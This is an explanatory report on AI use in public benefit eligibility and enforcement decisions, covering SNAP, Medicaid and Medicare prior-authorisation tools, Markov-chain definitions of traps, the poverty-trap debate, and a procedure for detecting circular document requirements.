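# Training AI benefits and enforcement administrators to detect decisions that trap people

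## How eligibility and enforcement decisions are made, and where AI now takes part

Public benefit programmes provide money, food, housing or medical care to people who meet conditions set in law. The agencies that run them make eligibility decisions, which settle whether a person gets a benefit and how much, and enforcement decisions, which settle whether a person has broken a rule and what they owe or lose for it. Agencies have used computers for both for decades, and they now also use AI to check files, score cases and, in some programmes, propose the outcome. An AI administrator is an AI system that makes, recommends or carries out these decisions for an agency. A decision can leave a person with no way to recover even when it is correct under the rule that governs it, though critics of these systems mostly worry about mistakes.

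In an invented case, Rosa lives in a hostel and receives food and cash assistance. At her yearly renewal, a caseworker finds that her identity card expired last month. The rules require a valid card, so the agency closes her case. She goes to the licensing office to renew the card, but the clerk requires recent proof of address. The only proof she can get is a letter from the hostel, which writes letters only for people whose beds the assistance programme pays for. The programme stopped paying for Rosa's bed when the agency closed her case. She appeals, and the hearing officer confirms that the card had expired on the day of the decision and upholds the closure.

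Nobody in this story made a mistake. An auditor who checked the offices' files one at a time would mark every decision correct, and an AI system trained to agree with that auditor would get full marks too. But Rosa is in a trap, which is roughly a harmful situation that she can't escape through any sequence of steps open to her.

### The stages of a case

Many benefits are means-tested, which means a household qualifies only if its income, and in some programmes its savings, falls below a limit. The benefit often shrinks as income rises. Medicaid, which states run under federal rules, is health insurance mainly for people with low incomes. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who have worked and contributed for long enough and can no longer do substantial work. It has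 no savings test, but earnings above a certain level can end the payments.

An eligibility case begins when a person applies and states their income, household and address. The agency verifies those statements against wage and tax records, and asks for documents where the records are missing or disagree. A SNAP applicant has at least ten days to produce them. The agency may then deny the application because the person does not qualify, or issue a procedural denial because a document never arrived. An approval lasts for a fixed period and ends in a renewal, which repeats much of the verification. The agency terminates benefits when a renewal fails or a change of circumstances puts the household over the limit. On appeal, a hearing officer asks whether the agency applied its rule properly to the facts. This review can catch mistakes, but it did not help Rosa because the agency had made none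 in her case.

The stages are also merging. In a case study of Medicaid, the health-AI coalition CHAI (2026) argues that new work requirements, whose exemptions are often complex and time-limited, turn eligibility from a one-time determination into continuous adjudication. With more checks, a case can be closed at more points.

In an enforcement case the agency makes the first move. It starts from a flag, such as an employer's wage report that does not match what a claimant declared. The agency sends a notice with a deadline for reply. If the person does not answer, or answers unconvincingly, the agency makes a finding, perhaps of honest error, perhaps of fraud. A penalty may follow: in US unemployment insurance, fraud adds at least 15 per cent to the debt. Collection comes next, through deductions from later benefits, seized tax refunds or a share of wages. The person can appeal, but the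 clock usually starts on the date the agency mailed its decision, so someone who has moved house may miss the deadline before learning of the finding. (Many programmes excuse a late appeal for good cause, if the person knows to ask.)

Eligibility and enforcement cases affect each other. A renewal that turns up undeclared income can lead to an enforcement case, and the resulting debt can then reduce the benefit.

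### Three kinds of system, and the information that reaches them

A fixed rule engine is a program that applies conditions written by people, such as refusing a three-person household whose income exceeds the limit. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can in principle check every line, but agencies have bought engines they could not explain. Arkansas used a fixed algorithm to set the hours of home care that Medicaid would fund, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who won a lawsuit against the state over it, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half Arkansas had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically".

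A statistical scoring model produces a number, such as the estimated chance that a case contains a payment error. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes the agency has recorded. The patterns in the model are not legal rules, and the score has no legal force of its own. Someone has to choose the score at which a worker opens the file.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of system. They take in ordinary text and images, such as a doctor's letter or a photographed payslip. Developers can also connect them to databases and other software, so one agent can look up a record, compare it with the letter and draft a notice.

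The three systems receive quite different information. A rule engine uses only the fields of a form, so if the form has no field for why a payslip is late, the reason cannot affect the result. A scoring model may also use years of case history, but only as recorded variables. A language-model agent can take account of the explanation in the letter if the agency passes the letter on.

None of the three kinds of system ordinarily contains other agencies' rules. A system at Rosa's benefits office would include the requirement for a valid card but nothing about how the licensing office issues one. The same gap exists even between programmes that serve the same households. StateScoop reports that applicants must typically apply for Medicaid and SNAP separately, and that when states check compliance, Medicaid looks backward from the application date while SNAP looks forward. A tool built for one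 programme could apply that programme's timing rule perfectly and still miss a conflict with the other's. Of the three kinds, only a language-model agent could read another agency's rulebook in its original prose and work through how the requirements interact, and someone would first have to give it the rulebook and the task.

The other gap in the record is what happens after the case closes. The agency records "verification not received" and stops collecting data on the case, so the file doesn't show whether the person later found the document or went without food or medicine. In a model's training data, such a closure looks like a finished case.

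Official measurement has a similar gap. The SNAP payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households in the programme. It does not count wrongly rejecting an applicant as an error (Route Fifty, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026, citing the Brookings Institution). Reviewers measure wrongful denials separately, but the payment error rate is the measure that now costs states money.

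### What agencies use in late 2026

One large reason states are buying AI is that payment errors will soon cost them money. Under the federal budget law of July 2025, states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will start paying part of SNAP benefits. Their share will be 5 per cent of benefits for a rate between 6 and 8 per cent, 10 per cent for a rate between 8 and 10, and 15 per cent above that, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*. The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent. Maryland, whose rate was 13.64 per cent the year before, could owe up to $240 million a year, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State Eyes AI for Benefits Efficiency* (2026). The state is leading a project to build open-source AI for the verification stage.

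Comparing these tools requires knowing what their output does. A system sorts if it picks out cases or details for a worker to look at. It recommends if it proposes an outcome that a person then accepts or rejects. It decides if its output takes effect unless somebody objects.

Most of the SNAP tools now in use sort cases. Michigan's MiCARA combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $8.60 per review. The state says that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed the most useful figure, how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Each false flag can send a household back to verification with a deadline running. The American Civil Liberties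 Union of Michigan has objected to the tool, arguing that AI makes errors of its own, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

Nevada paid the software company SAS about $1 million for a system that ranks cases by their risk of error so that workers can start with the riskiest. SAS reported that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says that no one has wrongly lost benefits or had to wait for them because of it. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors, over the objections of seven of the state's members of Congress. Stratman's *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* describes a New York City tool that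 looks for mismatched calculations before a worker processes the case.

A tool that only sorts cases still determines whom the agency questions, though it is not yet strictly an AI administrator. The line between sorting and recommending depends on how much time the worker has, so staff shortages are a concern. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The remark does not directly describe the state employees who decide SNAP cases, but states are short of reviewers too. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services told legislators that his department could check only a relatively small number of cases by hand.

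Some states are introducing Medicaid chatbots that answer questions about eligibility. The chatbots don't make or recommend decisions, but a wrong answer could keep someone from applying. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini models on how applicants for unemployment insurance submit information at the start of a claim. This help with intake is far more cautious than Michigan's use of automation in unemployment claims a decade earlier. Michigan's rule-based system, MiDAS, made decisions itself and issued fraud findings, many of them with no human review. Blake reports that roughly 40,000 people were wrongly accused in two years; when the state reviewed over 22,000 of the findings, 93 per cent involved no fraud.

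In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model since 2022 to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit. Officials make the decisions. An advance is a loan that covers the weeks before the first payment, so a delay affects people who have said they cannot wait. In December 2024 *The Guardian* published an internal assessment in which the department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model flagged.

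### Medicare's prior-authorisation trial

The federal government has gone further in Medicare, the health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Medicare is not means-tested, so the decisions are about whether it will pay for a treatment. Private insurers often require prior authorisation, which is approval before a doctor treats a patient. Traditional Medicare had mostly not required it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain.

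The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the procedure in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A doctor can send a request with medical records to a technology company under contract to CMS, either directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare claims. If the company affirms the request, Medicare will generally pay; otherwise, the regional contractor must deny the claim. If a doctor treats a patient without sending a request, the same company reviews the claim before payment. Doctors may resubmit a rejected request without limit and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the ordinary appeal process covers denied claims. GAO concluded that the arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

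PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the AI issues initial decisions and a licensed clinician must sign off every refusal. The AI therefore recommends refusals rather than deciding them, while approvals are closer to automatic. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, said that doctors get an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of the cases where the clinical data support approval.

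The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas the regional contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. CMS withholds payment for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and it pays a lower rate to companies with poor quality scores. The quality penalty is weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. EFF also reports from these records that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

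CMS promised answers within three days, but at the University of Washington's hospitals they took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell opposes the trial, but CMS's own letters also describe delays. In February it told the New Jersey vendor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, and it wrote to the Arizona vendor after learning that no decision letters had gone out. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, found such warnings to four of the six companies. New Jersey's vendor said it had resolved most causes of its backlog, and Arizona's said its workflows met the deadlines by the end of February. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost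 necessary care.

A patient may still go untreated after a prompt decision, because the doctor needs a tracking number to schedule the procedure. One provider told CMS of waits of more than a month and a half for one.

It is hard to tell how many of the refusals come from AI errors. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation republished by Local News Matters, describes a Tulsa radiologist who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet received a refusal citing numbness. Doctors there suspect that the AI invents or garbles facts. Humata's chief executive had not heard of any such cases. A tired human reviewer could also make the same mistake.

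Most WISeR refusals are delays rather than traps, because doctors can resubmit and appeal. The account of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state, is closer to a trap. Back pain had left him unable to leave the house or drive when the programme refused his injection on 4 March. While his provider appealed, he tried to pay for the injection himself and was refused again, an attempt that a vendor's record of response times would not show. Approval came on 30 March, and he can walk again.

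The trial is still running. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled. The stopgap law that funds the programme expires on 11 December 2026.

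## What it means to be trapped: absorbing states and closed sets

Whether Rosa is trapped depends on what she can do next and what she can do after that, so a model of her case has to include sequences of steps. The standard way to build one is to list states and the transitions between them. A state consists of the parts of a person's situation that affect future decisions, such as the documents she holds, what she owes, whether she is enrolled, and which deadlines are running. A transition is a move from one state to another, as when a clerk issues a card or an agency closes a case.

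One state is reachable from another if some sequence of steps open to the person leads there. An absorbing state is one that a person can't leave after entering. *States and Chains* defines a closed set as a group of states with no transition to any state outside it, so a person inside may move among its states forever but can't leave the group.

A trap is a harmful absorbing state or closed set from which a person cannot reach something they need and could otherwise qualify for. "Otherwise" needs a limit, because anyone could qualify for anything if enough rules were ignored. In an eligibility case, it means that the person meets the conditions that define who the programme is for, such as low income or disability, and fails only on proof, procedure or a penalty.

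People often describe these situations as loops. Suppose a man applies for aid, the agency refuses because he has no proof of address, he reapplies, and the agency refuses again for the same reason. Neither "applied" nor "refused" is an absorbing state, since he leaves each within weeks, and his file shows plenty of activity. But together they form a closed set, which makes the loop irreversible. A program that searched only for absorbing states would miss it. *Class structure*, an online text on Markov chains, gives a similar example in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle that can be entered but not left, and the model has no absorbing state.

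### A worked example

Adding probabilities to the transitions gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. The table describes an invented programme. Each row is a person's state this month, and the numbers are the chances of being in each state next month.

| This month | Enrolled | Under review | Cut off | No longer needs aid | Locked out |
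|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Under review | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

"No longer needs aid" and "locked out" are absorbing states. A locked-out person still needs the aid but can never get it again. The other three states are transient, meaning everyone eventually leaves them for good.

How likely is each ending? Statistics LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* derives the answer:

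B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

Q, the block under the first three columns, contains the chances of moving among the transient states. R, the block under the last two columns, contains the chances of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. Each entry of B is the chance of finishing in a particular absorbing state after starting in a particular transient state.

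The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ equals the sum I + Q + Q² + …, where Qᵏ gives the chances of being in each transient state after k months. Adding these chances gives the expected number of months in each state. Someone now enrolled will spend an average of 17.9 months enrolled, 1.8 under review and 1.07 cut off before the case ends one way or the other. People can become locked out only from "cut off", with a 0.10 chance each month, so this person's chance of being locked out is 1.07 × 0.10, or 10.7 per cent. The same calculation gives 16.1 per cent for someone under review and 28.6 per cent for someone already cut off.

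Now suppose the agency requires anyone re-enrolling to show a document that only enrolled people can get. (The next section covers such prerequisite cycles.) The monthly chance of returning from "cut off" to "enrolled" falls from 0.40 to zero, and the monthly chance of staying cut off rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The chance of eventually being locked out rises from 10.7 to 37.5 per cent for an enrolled person, and to 100 per cent for anyone who is cut off.

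The new rule causes no extra cut-offs. In both versions, 37.5 per cent of enrolled people lose their aid at least once, but under the old rules most of them get it back. An auditor comparing the review decisions before and after the change would see no difference in accuracy.

"Cut off" and "locked out" now form a closed set. "Cut off" isn't absorbing, because people leave it, but they can only move to "locked out", which is worse. They stay cut off for ten months on average, so a monitoring system that flagged only lockouts would detect the trap that much later.

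If some people can never reach an absorbing state, like the man who keeps reapplying, I − Q has no inverse and the formula fails. Finding the closed sets first and treating each one as a single absorbing state fixes this. The resulting probabilities could also serve as a penalty in training an AI administrator, an idea a later section examines.

### Permanent changes, delays and persistent poverty

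The state "no longer needs aid" is as permanent as "locked out", but it isn't a trap, because the person isn't missing anything she needs. The two states are mathematically alike, so someone has to decide which ones are harmful. Agency files are little help, since the file for either one may contain only the words "case closed".

A long delay isn't a trap either, if it ends. Michael Edgerly, the Medicare patient who waited until 30 March for approval of his injection, was in a transient state, however painful. Even a state that someone has a 98 per cent chance of staying in each month is transient in the model, though leaving it will take 50 months on average. But some needs expire before help arrives. Rent assistance that comes after an eviction can't save the home, so a model of that case has to include the eviction date.

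A trap is harder to distinguish from persistent poverty. Kraay and McKenzie (2014), in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, point out that poverty can last without a trap, because low productivity can hold a country at the same low income wherever it starts. The test is to change only the starting point and see whether the outcome changes. If Rosa had held a valid card on the day of her renewal, she would still be enrolled, with the same income and the same needs. Her exclusion comes from the state she is in, so it meets the test for a trap.

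*Poverty Traps* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in India that fails the test. Arunachalam and Shenoy used data on 7,500 rural households over some 30 years and found no sign of a trap. Instead, households tended towards different levels of wealth depending on caste, and the upper-caste level was three times the disadvantaged-caste level. On that evidence, a one-off gift would not have permanently raised a disadvantaged-caste family's wealth. The family's poverty may be just as unfair as Rosa's, but it would need a different remedy.

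### Ways out that may not be open

Suppose Rosa could reopen her case with a court order, but she needs a lawyer to get one. If she has savings, or a legal aid office will take her case, she has a way out. If not, she is trapped, even though the order is available to other people. The definition of reachable includes the words "open to that person" because two people can receive identical refusals under identical rules and only one of them be trapped. If legal aid accepts one applicant in twenty, the route is open but few will get through it, and the problem is administrative burden.

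Now suppose that an official may waive the card requirement but doesn't have to. Researchers in automated planning call a state a dead end if no plan leads from it to the goal. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) compares problems in which an action can have several outcomes with simplified versions in which the planner chooses the outcome. Every dead end in the simplified version is also a dead end in the original, but the original can have others. Rosa could escape if she could choose the official's answer. But if she can ask only once and the answer is final, nothing she does can guarantee an escape.

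Rosa isn't trapped under this definition if officials sometimes grant such waivers. If they never do, she is trapped even though the rules allow a waiver. A detector that simply marked her case as safe would hide that her escape depends on someone else's choice. Showing that officials never grant waivers takes many records. Even if they refused all of 100 requests, the true approval rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. The rate can also change without any change in the rules. If an AI administrator took over these requests and refused them all, people in Rosa's position would become trapped.

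A way out can also expire. If Rosa has 90 days to appeal, she has a way out on day 89 but not on day 91, so her state has to include the days remaining. She may be trapped well before the deadline. If her appeal requires a document that takes six weeks to arrive, and nobody can extend the deadline, she is trapped when she has four weeks left.

### What happens when the state leaves out money or deadlines

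In the first version of the worked example, 40 per cent of people who are cut off re-enrol within a month. Suppose re-enrolling requires a replacement card, and half of the people in the programme can afford the card's fee while the other half will never be able to. Those who can pay have an 80 per cent chance of re-enrolling each month, and those who can't have no chance. In the month after people first lose their aid, the average chance of re-enrolling is 40 per cent, as in the table.

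A model that ignores whether people can pay would give every enrolled person a 10.7 per cent chance of ending up locked out. If the other monthly chances are the same for everyone, the true figures are 6.3 per cent for people who can pay and 37.5 per cent for people who can't. The model understates the second group's risk more than threefold. It also misses the trap, because it includes a route from "cut off" to "enrolled" that half of the people who are cut off can't use.

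Leaving out deadlines has a similar effect. If everyone who returns does so in the first 90 days, a model that averages over all months will show a modest chance of return in month six, when the real chance is zero.

The obvious fix is to add more facts to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million combinations. According to *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method is fast on every large case. A program that checks one person's case has less to search than one that checks a whole rulebook, because it can start from that person's present state and ignore most of the combinations.

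### The dispute over poverty traps

Economists have argued for decades about whether traps keep households poor. In the version they have tested most, a household's state is the assets it owns. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) defines a poverty trap by a threshold. Households below it lose assets until they settle at a low level, while otherwise identical households above it gain assets until they settle at a higher one. A graph of future assets against present assets is then S-shaped, and at the threshold it crosses the 45-degree line, where assets stay the same, from below.

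Kraay and McKenzie's review found little of the stagnation that such models predict. Between 1960 and 2010, income per person in the poorest fifth of the 110 countries they examined grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the richest fifth. Studies of households in China, Russia, Hungary, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Mexico found no trap, while studies in South Africa and in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar did. Kraay and McKenzie concluded that traps are rare and largely limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas. However, the household studies could have missed some traps, because many covered only a few years and few households are likely to be near a threshold at any one time.

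Balboni and colleagues got around the second problem by studying a programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation. It gave very poor women training and an asset of their choice, and 91 per cent of them chose a cow. The researchers followed about 6,000 households from 2007 to 2018, roughly half of them in randomly chosen areas that received the programme at the start. The gift moved thousands of households into the sparsely populated middle of the wealth distribution, where a threshold ought to be. The researchers found one at 9,309 taka (about $504 at purchasing power parity), slightly more than the price of a typical cow. Recipients above it tended to grow richer over the next 11 years, while those below it tended to slide back. The proposed explanation is that a cow is profitable only for a household that also has, say, a cart to get to market. But the experiment randomised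 only the cows, and households with carts may differ in other ways.

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, reanalysed the data and raised two objections, the first of which concerns logarithms. Four years after the transfer, 8.4 per cent of households reported owning nothing. Because zero has no logarithm, the original analysis divided assets by 1,000 and added 1 before taking logs. The choice of 1,000 strongly affects how large a fall to zero appears. A household that falls from 10,000 taka to nothing drops by 2.4 on this scale, but it would drop by 0.7 if assets were divided by 10,000 and by 9.2 if they were not divided at all. None of the four alternatives that Karlan and colleagues plotted against the original curve crosses the 45-degree line from below. Without logs, households grew richer on average from every starting point.

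The second objection, which I find more damaging, is about cow prices.

The original analysis valued each donated cow at the local price, and nearly half of the households lived where that price alone put them above the threshold. Of the 1,549 households that had reported no assets, about half counted as above it. When Karlan and colleagues analysed the areas with cheap and expensive cows separately, the steep part of the curve disappeared. The apparent threshold may therefore reflect better places to live rather than greater household assets. Karlan and colleagues also found no threshold in seven similar programmes, though they accept that the data may be too noisy to reveal one.

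Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Why do people stay poor?*, replied that the curve can't settle the question because it averages over households that differ. A mixture of more and less productive households can produce an S-shape when nobody is trapped, and it can hide a trap that some of them face. (The 40 per cent re-enrolment rate hid a trap in the same way.) They rely instead on the comparison with randomly chosen control areas and on the widening gap between the two groups of recipients over 11 years. They maintain that at least some households were trapped, but can't say which. Even households that escape may not gain much. McKenzie notes in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that the upper level in Bangladesh was only around $800, compared with $410 for the lower one.

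A more direct test is to randomise the size of the gift, as *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?* (Assaad, Osman and colleagues, 2026) did with 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt. Households received assets worth about $700, half that amount, or nothing. After 40 months, the full-transfer group owned 13,161 Egyptian pounds more than the control group's average of 6,654, and the half-transfer group owned 8,156 more. If a threshold lay between the two sizes, assets should have grown faster after the larger transfer, but they grew slightly faster, if anything, after the smaller one. Had the study used a single transfer size and compared households by what they already owned, the results would have looked consistent with a trap. But the experiment could only detect thresholds between the two sizes, and even the full transfer was too small to buy a cow.

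Smaller transfers don't work everywhere. IFPRI's *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (2026) describes a randomised evaluation of a cheaper programme in rural Ethiopia. The programme produced modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting improvement in consumption or food security. The transfer may have fallen short of a threshold, or it may have been too small to do much.

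Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* gives the broadest estimate, combining data from 27 randomised programmes in 17 countries. In 60 per cent of the studies, the average household's curve had more than one steady state, but only about a quarter of households were trapped. Assaad and colleagues object that this method still depends on comparing households with different assets, which would have misled them in Egypt. The evidence is against a single asset threshold explaining most poverty, but some households may well face one.

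Economists have to infer these thresholds from what happens to households over time. A benefits agency has its rules in writing, so it can often find out whether Rosa has a way back by tracing what each rule requires. It still needs case records to estimate how often people in her position actually make it back.

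## Circular requirements: when each document depends on another

Rosa needs a valid card to get her assistance back. The card requires proof of address, which depends on her hostel bed, which in turn depends on the assistance. This is a circular requirement, a set of conditions in which a person can meet each one only after meeting another.

The number of documents a programme asks for is a poor guide to whether its requirements are circular. An applicant who needs fifteen documents can get them all if she can order them so that each depends only on earlier ones. This may take months, and many people give up on such lists, but she has somewhere to start. Rosa needs only four documents, but she can't get any of them without first having another.

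### Identity papers that require identity papers

The smallest circular requirement involves two documents, each needed to get the other. A man in Fairfax, Virginia, lost all his belongings when his encampment burned down. The Department of Motor Vehicles told him he needed a birth certificate to replace his ID, and the state's vital statistics office told him he needed a photo ID to get a birth certificate. Tompkins (2004) reports his case in *Photo Identification Barriers Faced by Homeless Persons* and cites the same pair of rules in Florida.

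*Identification Documents and Name Changes* (AIDS Law Project of Pennsylvania) describes a longer circle in which a birth certificate requires a Social Security card, the card requires photo ID, and photo ID requires a birth certificate. *Social Security Administration Complicates the Ability for People to Get Identification* (Dunson, 2013) describes people who need a Social Security number to get the documents that the Social Security office asks for.

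Proof of address is another obstacle for people without an address. Tompkins counted at least 26 states that required it for a state ID, usually a lease, a mortgage document or a utility bill. The fee for an ID ran as high as $29. Some states waive it for homeless people, but a lawyer quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Without ID, Homeless Trapped in Vicious Cycle* (2017) said that often state workers don't know about the waiver or the waiver itself requires proof.

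Estimates of how many people lack these papers are old and rough. Invisible People's *Without ID, It’s Hard for Homeless People to Prove Themselves* cites a 2006 study by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which put the share of Americans without a state-issued ID at 11 per cent, or about 21 million people. The two numbers are consistent only if the 11 per cent refers to adult citizens, since 11 per cent of the whole population would have been about 33 million. The 21 million also includes many people who were not caught in a circular requirement and could have got a card by applying for one.

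The consequences are better documented for homeless people. Tompkins surveyed 56 service providers in 16 states, who together served 25,647 clients a year. They reported that 53.1 per cent of homeless people without photo ID were refused food stamps in a given month, and 45.1 per cent were refused Medicaid or other medical services. The providers were not a random sample, and people who seek their help may have more trouble than those who don't.

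Many of the food-stamp refusals were also unlawful, because food stamps, unlike Rosa's invented programme, did not require photo ID. The food-stamp office in Prince George's County, Maryland, wrongly told numerous applicants that they needed it, and many gave up. Software that checked only the written rules would have shown that all of these people could get food stamps.

Most of these papers depend on civil registration, the official recording of births, marriages and deaths. A person whose birth nobody registered cannot order a copy of the record. Late registration may be possible, but if the registrar asks for the parents' papers and nobody registered the parents' births either, the lack of registration passes from one generation to the next. Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, can also face a circular requirement when they need a birth record to prove their nationality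 and proof of nationality to get a birth record. Resolving a circular requirement would not help other stateless people, because no country will issue them proof of nationality at all.

### The Kafka Brigade's case method

A Dutch group called the Kafka Brigade looks for dysfunctional bureaucracy by following one person's case through every office involved. According to Kennisland's *The Kafkabrigade Network*, the project completed forty case studies in five years and then became an independent foundation. The group's founders published their method as a handbook, *Kafka in de polder* (de Jong, Zuurmond and colleagues, 2008).

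STBY's *Kafka in de polder* (2009), an account of the book, describes the steps of an investigation. The researchers explore the situation, choose a case, and interview the citizens involved, followed by civil servants, policy makers and outside experts. A joint review follows these interviews. The Brigade's director, Arjan Widlak, explains in Staatslabor's *How to tackle bureaucratic dysfunction* that the aim is to move from understanding a problem to committing to solve it, which includes defining what each party should do.

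Starting with the citizen makes sense because she may be the only person who has dealt with all the offices. The interviews with officials are also needed because she may have misunderstood a rule, or a clerk may have misapplied it. The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Lecturer Presents Findings on Bureaucracies* reports that Jorrit de Jong, who co-founded the group, told a Harvard audience that similar symptoms can have very different causes, so diagnosis has to come before remedies. For example, two people without ID cards can look identical in an agency's files when one is caught in a circular requirement and the other has never heard of the fee waiver.

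The method is slow, though, and it finds a circular requirement only after somebody is stuck in it. Forty cases in five years is a tiny number for an agency that handles thousands of renewals a month. A program could check every case if someone first wrote down what each document requires.

### A procedure for finding what a person can obtain

The check has five steps:

1. List each document with its alternative sets of prerequisites. A person needs everything in one set, but any one set is enough.
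2. Write down what the person holds now.
3. Go through the list and add every document for which the person has a complete set.
4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass adds nothing.
5. Whatever is still missing is unreachable.

Here is an invented set of rules for four documents.

| Document | What a person needs to get it |
|---|---|
| Photo ID | Birth certificate and proof of address |
| Birth certificate | Photo ID, or a passport |
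| Proof of address | Bank account (the bank's statement shows the address) |
| Bank account | Photo ID, or a passport |

A person who holds no documents can't complete any row, so the first pass adds nothing and all four documents are unreachable. A person who holds a passport gets a birth certificate and a bank account on the first pass. The bank account gives her proof of address on the second pass, and she gets photo ID on the third. The fourth pass adds nothing because she already has all four.

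The answer is right because the procedure lists every document the person can get and no others. Each document it adds is obtainable, because she already had everything that document required. If the procedure missed some documents she could get, one of those would be the first she got. At that point she would hold only documents on the procedure's list, so the procedure would have added that one too.

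Both people in the example face the same cycles. Photo ID requires a birth certificate, which may require photo ID, and a second cycle involves proof of address and the bank account. The person who already has a passport can use it to get the documents in both cycles. A program that flagged every cycle in the rules would therefore raise many false alarms, since most people already have some document they can use in this way.

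It would also miss people who are stuck without a cycle. Tompkins describes a man in Texas who needed letters from at least three relatives to get his birth certificate but was not in contact with that many. His requirements end at something he can't supply, rather than leading back to their starting point.

These are the only two possibilities. If a document is unreachable, every set of prerequisites for it contains something else unreachable. Tracing those missing items back leads either to one the person has no way to get, as in Texas, or to one already on the trail, as in Fairfax. A program can print this trail, which would help a caseworker much more than the word "unreachable".

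#### Opening a circle with one more alternative

In Pennsylvania, a client with no documents can still get a birth certificate, because a lawyer can order it using the lawyer's own photo ID and attorney's licence, according to the AIDS Law Project of Pennsylvania.

In the invented example, the same change would not be enough. The person who starts with nothing would get a birth certificate, but photo ID would still require proof of address, which requires a bank account, which requires photo ID. Accepting a shelter's letter as proof of address would not be enough by itself either, but the two changes together would let the person get everything. A single change to the first row would also work. If the licensing office accepted a caseworker's sworn statement in place of both the birth certificate and proof of address, the person would get photo ID on the first pass and could then get the rest.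 An agency can test each proposed alternative by adding it to the table and running the procedure again.

The procedure doesn't test whether an alternative is wise. Licensing officials worry about identity theft, and their association has argued that states should verify addresses because thieves and fraudsters often use them. Any route open to a person with no papers may also be open to an impostor. The lawyer's route reduces that risk by making a licensed professional answerable for the request, but it helps only people who can find a lawyer.

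#### Why the check is fast

Each alternative in the table is a Horn clause, a rule in which one or more positive conditions lead to a single conclusion. For example, if a person has a birth certificate and proof of address, she can get photo ID. People have encoded law in this form for decades. Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues did so for the British Nationality Act in 1986, with an extra device for negative conditions (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, *Confidently Wrong*, 2026).

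The check is fast because getting one document never makes the person lose another. The order in which she gets them doesn't affect which ones she ends up with, so the program doesn't have to compare orders. Every pass but the last adds at least one document, so fifty documents need at most 51 passes. A more efficient version counts the missing prerequisites in each set and lowers the count whenever the person gets one. It processes each mention of a prerequisite only once, so doubling the length of the rules roughly doubles the work.

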